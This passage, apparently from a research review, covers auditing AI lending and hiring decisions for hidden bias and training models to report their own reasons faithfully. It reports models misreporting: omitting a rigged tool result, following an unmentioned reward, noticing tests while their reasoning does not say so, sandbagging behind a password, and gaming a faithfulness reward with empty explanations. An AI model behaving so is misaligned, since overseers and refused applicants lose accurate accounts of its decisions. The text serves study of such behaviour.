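Karvonen and Marks checked for such damage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the intervention lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by only 0.1 percentage points but Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. With the generic prompts, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. With the realistic ones, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this rise seems too large for that alone to explain. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, and the intervention had raised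 every group to the level of the most favoured one, the average would have risen by only 12 points. The intervention probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone.

The gap between the two groups will also shrink if the altered model approves almost every applicant, which can mislead an auditor. The auditor should therefore repeat the intervention, moving the activations by the same amount in a random direction, and confirm that the gap remains. They should also check that high repayments still lead to refusals. If not, the altered model no longer resembles the lender's system closely enough to explain its decisions.

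### Hiring weights before and after alignment training

In the later stage of training, often called alignment training, developers adjust a model towards responses that people prefer. Researchers can examine which influences this stage introduced when the versions from before and after it are both available. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in their qualifications and whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status.

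The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to each difference:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each candidate, and one of the weights adjusts for the order of the résumés. After alignment training, the average weight for being female was 0.119, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^0.119, or about 1.13. A model would therefore choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 percent of the time. An extra year of education gives about the same advantage. The weight was 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates.

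In ten before-and-after comparisons, alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the disability penalty by 152 percent. But the weights on qualifications also rose, by 235 to 352 percent, because the earlier versions had barely responded to anything in the résumés. Relative to qualifications, the weights on gender and race grew by only about 10 to 50 percent, and the disability penalty shrank by about 25 to 44 percent. So the title's claim that alignment "amplifies" the role of disability is true only of the absolute weight.

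Wang and colleagues also found that models gave more credit for the same general skills when the candidate was a woman, Black or disabled. An explanation that cites a woman's skills could therefore be true but leave out that the same skills would have counted for less in a man. The models answered only "1" or "2", so the study doesn't test explanations. To test them, an auditor would have to compare the estimated weights with the reasons the system gives.

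Wang and colleagues changed one label on a candidate and measured how far this moved the model's activation towards choosing that candidate. In the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, alignment training shifted this measure by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, even the shift for disability was slightly positive (+0.049). The last-layer measure is almost the same as the model's output, so it mostly reflects how the model behaves. The values in earlier layers show which way a representation points, but not whether the decision depends on it, because the researchers didn't remove it.

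They suggest that disabled candidates fared worst because disability came up least often in the alignment data. In the safety portion of Olmo's data, 4.6 percent of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three groups in one model family's data is weak evidence for it. Retraining a model on more balanced data would test it properly.

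### Associations that behaviour doesn't show

A model might also associate a group with lower ability without any visible effect on its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such associations in three small open models. They calculated a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences in which the user claimed to be a beginner. They then added statements such as "I'm a woman" to work-related questions and measured the projection on the expertise direction and the reading level of the model's answer.

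The projection varied with race, gender and income, while the reading level varied mainly with income. Gemma 2 2B, for example, had higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The evidence on race and gender is tentative, however, because the main chart's caption reports no significant differences between these groups, while the text describes several. Reading level is also a crude measure of behaviour, since two answers can be equally easy to read but give different advice.

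Fuentes and Mueller next tested whether the direction could affect hiring by pushing the model's activations along it, a method known as steering. Gemma 2 2B normally accepted 49.6 percent of candidates. It accepted 74.6 percent when pushed towards expertise and 24.8 percent when pushed the other way. Steering shows that a representation can affect a decision, but not that it normally does, because the push can be much larger than any difference between real applicants. Fuentes and Mueller pushed by five or ten times the average difference between the expert and beginner sentences. Changing a candidate's race or gender moved Gemma 2 2B's expertise score only between 34.9 and 35.1.

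According to the main text, the internal signals behind hiring decisions differed across groups, but according to the appendix, neither the expertise scores nor the hiring rates differed significantly. The study therefore doesn't establish a hidden bias in hiring. An association that affects no decision also doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. It could still be a reason to test the system under more conditions, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after they made the prompts realistic.

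### Turning activations into text

Each of these methods requires the auditor to name an attribute first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that doesn't. It uses three copies of the same model and trains two of them as follows:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and copy one of its activations.
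2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation.
4. The researchers measure how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.
5. They adjust the verbaliser towards descriptions that lead to closer matches, adjust the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately, and repeat the process.

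The training needs no record of what an activation really means. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't easily restore it, and the match will be worse. The researchers score the result as follows:

score = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still lose some information, which could easily include a weak influence on a loan decision.

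Descriptions could score well without being readable or true. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained it on text summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model might be processing. The verbaliser and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, so the researchers tested the descriptions after reordering them, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

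### Content missing from the written reasoning

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, so a reader would have assumed the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers then used a separate method to trace which internal features had influenced the answer, and the results supported the same account.

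Another experiment tested whether the model used what the descriptions reported. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they pushed its activations in a random direction. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its answer in this setting, but the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when they used Anthropic's public service.

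Most of the results concern safety tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions referred to being tested in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model's reasoning never did. The figure was 26 percent for a set of programming problems and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations with users. The researchers examined 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if even one description referred to a test. Because the percentages depend on this method, they recommend using them only for comparisons. As expected, when the researchers made test questions more realistic, references to testing became less common or stayed the same in all 11 tests.

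The descriptions can include traits that the text only hints at, such as a user's gender or occupation, which makes them useful for auditing a loan decision. If the description of an activation just before "Refuse" mentioned the applicant's ethnicity, the auditor would have a new factor to test.

### When the description is wrong

The descriptions often include false details. One description of a short rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

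An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is itself a language model and can add its own inferences. If an activation represents only the postcode, for example, the verbaliser might associate that postcode with immigrant families and write that the applicant's ethnicity is a concern, even though the original model made no such inference. That description would be plausible but unfaithful, like the self-explanation it was supposed to check.

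Descriptions can also leave things out. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, signs that it was aware of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in its written reasoning. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written statement of this awareness didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of ethnicity from the descriptions as evidence that it played no part.

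Anthropic recommends looking for themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other methods. Its evaluation supports using the descriptions to find leads. In one exercise, AI auditors tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent without them. A loan auditor should test any lead from a description with edited files and, where possible, by removing the relevant direction.

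### Checks an outside auditor can run today

What an outside auditor can do depends mainly on whether the model's weights are public.

| Check | Open model | Commercial model with private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find a direction and remove it | Yes, and Karvonen and Marks have published their code | Only with the developer's help |
| Compare versions before and after alignment training | Yes, if the developer has released both | Only with the developer's help |
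| Turn activations into text | Yes, with ready-made tools for some models | Only with the developer's help |

If the lender runs an open model on its own computers, removing a direction is the most useful of these checks because it tests whether the model uses the attribute. The auditor needs example texts that differ in the attribute, a way to alter activations, and enough repeated runs to measure the decisions. The example texts should come from outside the audited files so the result doesn't depend on those files' quirks.

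For some open models, the auditor can also try the text descriptions without special equipment, because Neuronpedia, a public website for examining models' internals, hosts Anthropic's tools for those models. Training such a tool for another model takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. If the lender has adapted an open model to its own data, a tool made for the original may still work, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so the auditor would normally describe only a few activations, such as those at the postcode, at the repayments and just before the decision.

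A lender that rents a commercial model can't give the auditor the access these checks require. The auditor could run them on an open model that makes similar decisions, but the results wouldn't show how the rented model reached its decisions. The auditor would need the rented model's developer to run the checks or provide a restricted interface. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still report that the postcode changed the decision and that the explanation left it out, but not whether the model was using the postcode to infer ethnicity.

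## Training models to report their own reasons

An auditor can show that a lender's explanations leave out the postcode, but that finding doesn't make the explanations more faithful. Several research teams have therefore tried to train models to report their reasons accurately. The first question is whether a model can find out what its reasons were.

### The argument that models can't explain themselves

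Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model asked to explain an answer just runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the answer, which the model can't do if it has no access to them while writing. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change both texts, but Sarkar thinks the explanation would be just as ungrounded.

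Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. They can still help people think. For example, a loan officer could read one as a list of arguments for and against the loan. But Sarkar wants systems to add a disclaimer that a language model cannot explain its own behaviour.

The argument is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because the model wrote it. But it assumes that the model has no access to what produced the answer, which is doubtful. The model may be able to reuse intermediate results from the decision, or work through the decision again internally. Experiments can test whether models do either.

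### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than another model could with the same data and resources. They asked models about answers the models hadn't yet given, such as what the second character would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without first writing out the answer or any reasoning.

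The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own answers, then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same kind and number of facts about Llama. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35 percent, so more data didn't close the gap.

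In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new facts about itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old 21.7 percent.

These results are evidence against the strongest form of Sarkar's claim. But a model can predict its answer without being able to identify the reasons for it. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, by working out the answer internally and then reporting its second character. A model could predict in the same way that it would refuse the van loan, without identifying the postcode as the reason.

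Self-simulation would help an auditor if the model could also simulate its decision on the same file with a different postcode, and compare the two. The researchers ran a similar test, asking models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 percent of the time, so Llama had no advantage on the question closest to the one an auditor would ask. The models also failed to predict simple properties of longer texts, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

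### Concepts injected into a model

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers recorded the pattern of activations for a known concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added this pattern to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

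Injecting a concept usually makes a model write about it, so a model could appear to detect the injection just by reading its own output. To rule this out, the researchers counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. It didn't detect weak injections, and strong ones confused it. After one injection of "dust", a model wrote that it could see a tiny speck. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other models in the study, which suggests that the ability may grow as models improve. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

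Another experiment shows why even a successful report needs checking. Anthropic researchers asked a model about a crooked painting and forced it to answer "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to write that, it usually apologised and called the word an accident. They then repeated the test after adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations. This time the model accepted the word as intentional and said it had been thinking of a short story in which bread came up. Anthropic concludes that the model checked its earlier internal state, and the change in its answer supports this. But the story was made up, so the model seems to have drawn on its internal state and invented a reason in the same reply.

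So a model can sometimes report on its internal state, but not reliably enough for an audit. The injections were also artificial, and the researchers could adjust their strength until the model detected them. A postcode that tips a borderline loan decision might produce a much weaker signal.

### Implanting preferences

Developers usually train a model on examples of correct answers, known as labels. A model's explanations of its own decisions don't come with labels, so researchers have to create or find cases in which they know at least part of the real reason for a decision.

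Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did it by giving models preferences that the researchers had chosen at random. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. The options always differed in five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a weight between −100 and +100. A character chose the option with the higher total:

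total = sum of (weight × value of the attribute)

Here is an invented example, with each attribute's value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Flat A | Flat B | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Quiet | 80 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 60 |
| Walkability | −10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −20 |

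Flat A scores 54 − 20 + 16 + 16 − 6 = 60, and Flat B scores 24 − 8 + 6 + 72 − 1 = 93, so Macbeth chooses Flat B. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, but never showed them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights.

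For GPT-4o, the correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it used was 0.54. For the original GPT-4o, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, the correlation was only 0.10, so the trained model wasn't just guessing what people usually want from a flat. But a model can still make serious errors at this level of correlation. In the table, where the correlation is about 0.53, the model reports that Macbeth likes high ceilings when he dislikes them.

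Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. It also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't implanted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

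The improvement on new characters matters most for audits, because the biases that audits look for, such as a preference for certain postcodes, are not implanted deliberately. It is also harder to interpret, because a model's ordinary preferences about flats probably resemble most people's. A model could therefore report them fairly accurately by using common sense, and the training may partly have taught the models to express common sense as numbers. The researchers say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

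### Using interpretability results as labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their labels from methods for examining a model's internals. They kept one model fixed as the target and trained another model, or a copy of the target, to explain it. They tried three tasks:

- describing what an internal feature represents
- predicting how the output would change if part of the model's activations came from a different text
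- predicting how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint.

On the first task, copies of the target usually did best. The researchers used the descriptions to predict when a feature would be active in ordinary text. The correlation between predicted and real activity was about 0.50 for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.21 for Qwen3-8B, and at most 0.34 for a Llama model about nine times larger. The copy also needed less data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, it reached 71 percent of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own.

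Removing hints is the task most like testing a loan explanation, and the results were mixed. After training, Qwen predicted the exact effect on its own answers 62.7 percent of the time. Llama did so for its own answers 18.2 percent of the time, slightly below its 21.0 percent before training. Qwen predicted the effect on Llama's answers 33.1 percent of the time, so a lender using Llama would have got better explanations from Qwen. Li and colleagues still see a form of privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

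These labels can be wrong because they depend on the tools that produce them. When the researchers examined 100 of the lowest-scoring feature descriptions, they blamed only 27 percent of the errors on the trained model and many of the rest on faulty labels or inconsistent scoring. A lender that trained a model to report whether it had used ethnicity would face a similar problem if the internal direction it took to represent ethnicity partly represented social class.

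### An adapter for reporting implanted behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted whole behaviours instead of numerical preferences. They made many altered copies of a model, each with a known behaviour. Some downplayed medical problems, and others answered maths questions correctly only if the user gave a password. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model or removed.

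*Introspection Adapters* trains one adapter on many altered copies together. At each step, the researchers attach the adapter to several of the copies and adjust only the adapter, so that each copy describes its own behaviour more accurately. Because the same adapter has to work for all the copies, it can't succeed by memorising a single description.

Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter also worked on models altered by very different methods, and on the original model, which they had not used in training. They used it to successfully audit models that other researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The adapter worked better on larger models.

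An adapter like this could give a loan auditor leads. If the lender's model with the adapter attached reported that it favoured certain postcodes, the auditor could test those postcodes with edited files. But a general tendency doesn't explain an individual refusal. Withholding correct answers until someone gives a password is also much more conspicuous than a 3-point shift in approvals. The method requires access to the weights, but the lender can remove the adapter after the audit, so the training need not affect any loan decisions.

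### Rewarding disclosure

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the test with planted cues into a training method. They added either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", to a question and recorded whether the addition changed the model's answer. If it did, an explanation received a reward of 1 for mentioning the addition and 0 for leaving it out. If it didn't, the rewards were reversed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to give explanations that received higher rewards. They used equal numbers of additions that changed the answer and additions that didn't, so the model couldn't do well by always or never mentioning them.

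They measured the result with the phi score, the correlation between what changes the answer and what the explanation mentions.

| Addition and model | Before training | After training | After training, on unfamiliar kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Opinion, Qwen3-8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Random word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
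| Random word, Qwen3-8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

If both kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.664 would mean that about 83 explanations in 100 treated the opinion correctly, compared with 52 before training. This is a large improvement for about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card. But the improvement carried over poorly to other questions, except when Qwen was tested with opinions.

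It carried over even less to other kinds of addition. The best score was 0.178, for Llama. Cheah and colleagues' results table gives this score for a model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and only 0.057 for the reverse. But they attribute the 0.178 to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, which would be surprising and encouraging. With scores this low, a lender can't assume that a model trained to admit the influence of a colleague's note would also admit the influence of a postcode.

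The researchers also used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The models got better at this, but still didn't mention the addition when they explained themselves. Some wrote that it had no effect. So a model that can identify an influence when asked about it may still leave it out of an explanation.

### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

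All the labels so far come from artificial set-ups, but CHIVE, a 2026 project, looks for causes in ordinary use. An AI agent reads a model's responses to thousands of real user requests and picks out surprising ones. It then edits the request behind each one and reruns the model until it has isolated the cause. In one case, a model kept misreading the range of a simple computer function. The error almost disappeared when the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the misleading names had probably caused it.

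The researchers used these investigations to train models in two ways. Some models learned to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and their predictions improved in every setting, including tests with planted hints that hadn't been part of training. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

Training other models to answer the open question of why they had done something, which is what a refused applicant asks, gave much weaker results. On the hint tests, only the largest model clearly improved, from 0.59 to 0.68 on a measure of how well its explanations picked out the hints that mattered. The explanations helped weaker observer models predict the effects of edits, but made stronger observers' predictions worse.

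The contrast matters because an auditor who has already thought of the postcode can change it and rerun the file. Training would be most useful if it made models report causes that nobody had thought to test, but the project found little evidence that it does.

### Labels that go stale

Training a model to explain itself can also change its decisions, which makes some of the training labels false. Suppose a colleague's note changes the model's decision on a loan file from approval to refusal, so the file is labelled "the note mattered". During training, the model becomes less sensitive to notes, and it now approves the loan with or without this one. If it has learned the label perfectly, it will wrongly report that the note mattered.

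Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed the model's answers only once, before training, and they acknowledge that these labels may have become outdated. They didn't measure how much training changed the model's decisions. They say in one place that their evaluation used the trained model's current decisions, and in another that it used the original ones. If it used the original ones, the score of 0.664 measures how well the explanations match the model's decisions before training, which may differ from those of the trained model that wrote the explanations.

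The obvious remedy is to recompute the labels throughout training, which takes many more runs. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this may not always be necessary. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a certain cue were removed, using labels from before training. At the same time, they penalised the model for changing its behaviour:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

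Training reduces the loss, and λ sets how much a change in behaviour adds to it. The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some of the old labels no longer matched it. None of the training labels were based on the new behaviour. In the cases where the old label was out of date, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82 percent for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63 percent for decisions about whether to refuse a request.

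Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the labels have to stay reasonably close to the model's behaviour during training. When they made some of the labels wrong at random, the effect appeared if at least 70 percent were still correct and collapsed at 60 percent or below. But 70 percent isn't a general threshold, because the effect also appeared when all the labels came from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own labels only 53 percent of the time. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88 to 69 percent, but they still described Qwen better than they described Llama.

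The explanations were also mostly accurate for behaviour that the model learned separately. The researchers taught the model to answer nonsense questions in a certain way, without training it to explain those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5 percent of the time on these questions, and 79.8 percent of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen.

In their ICML summary, Guo and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to keep updating the labels. That is reasonable for their tasks, but the 63 percent result on refusals means the explanations often failed to match the model's new behaviour. The researchers also trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, and told it which cue to consider. A lender that retrained its model every few months would still have to check whether the explanations still matched the model's decisions.

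### Self-report or imitation

A model can learn to write accurate explanations without introspecting. After thousands of examples, it may have learned only that models like itself usually follow a teacher's opinion on hard questions. Another model could learn the same thing from the same examples, so researchers compare the model with an outside model trained on them. This comparison is fairer than the one by Mayne and colleagues, whose outside models had not been trained on examples from the model they stood in for.

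| Study | What the models predicted | Target | Target's own accuracy | Outsider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short answers | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up would change the answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
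| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

The CHIVE researchers ran the same comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. They don't know why their result differs from the one for Qwen in the table. The evidence for privileged access is therefore fairly good for simple facts about short answers, but contradictory for the influence of a cue on a decision, which is what an auditor needs to know.

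Researchers can also change a model and see whether its reports change with it. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would keep repeating them after the change, but the models in the experiments by Binder and Guo often reported their new behaviour. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations inside the model between pairs of questions and measured how much each swap changed the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty used some of the same internal processing to answer and to explain, which is stronger evidence of self-report than accuracy alone.

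A refused applicant needs an accurate reason, whether or not the model found it by introspection. If an outside model explains the lender's decisions just as well, the lender can use that instead. But explanations learned by imitation are likely to fail when a case differs from the training examples, or when the lender's model has changed since training. An auditor should therefore test trained explanations on factors that weren't used in training, and repeat the tests after every update.

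### Explanations that only satisfy the score

Rewarding a model for a faithfulness score could produce explanations that raise the score without informing anyone. Cheah and colleagues checked for this and found no significant increase in copying from the question. But the explanations got shorter, especially when they didn't mention the addition. The researchers suggest that the models were avoiding the risk of naming something irrelevant. A short explanation might also leave out true reasons that the test didn't cover.

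A more serious weakness is that the reward depends only on whether the added word, or a variant of it, appears in the explanation. In one published example, the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into a possible answer about someone giving directions, and this changed the model's choice. The trained model explained that the person would carry on without worrying about being organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation earned the full reward, although a reader couldn't tell from it that the word had changed the model's choice. "I ignored my teacher's opinion" would also earn the reward, even if the opinion had decided the answer.

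If a lender used this reward, its model could learn to write explanations that list the postcode among the facts of the file, or deny that it mattered, whenever the postcode had led to a refusal. A better reward would require the explanation to give the postcode as a reason and state whether it counted for or against the applicant. But another model would probably have to judge whether the explanation did this, and the lender's model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

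Training could also make a later audit less informative. If the developer has rewarded a model for naming teachers' opinions and colleagues' notes, a good result on those cues shows that the training worked for them, but gives little evidence that the model would report being influenced by a postcode. Plunkett and colleagues mention a related concern, that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most capable models directly on their chains of thought because this could encourage them to deceive. Training a model to describe its decisions separately from its chain of thought might avoid that, but nobody has shown that it does.

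### Decisions about people

None of these studies trained a model to explain decisions about loan applicants, job candidates or patients. The characters in Plunkett's study chose between loans, but as borrowers comparing offers. The moral judgements in Guo's study come closest, since the model judged whether the person telling the story was in the wrong, but its verdicts had no consequences for that person.

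A lender could try the approach on its own system. It would take several thousand past applications, change one fact in each, and run both versions through the model many times. The change in the refusal rate would be the training label. The lender would then train the model to report which facts had mattered and by how much, and test it on facts left out of the training. For example, if it trained the model on changes to income, debts and employment, it could check whether the model also correctly reported the influence of the postcode.

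The results so far suggest that this would be the hardest part, since training a model to report one kind of influence has often failed to teach it to report another. A lender may also hesitate to train a model to write that an applicant's ethnicity counted against her, because every such letter would be evidence of discrimination. The lender would also have to correct the decisions, which would change the model's behaviour and make some of the training labels out of date.
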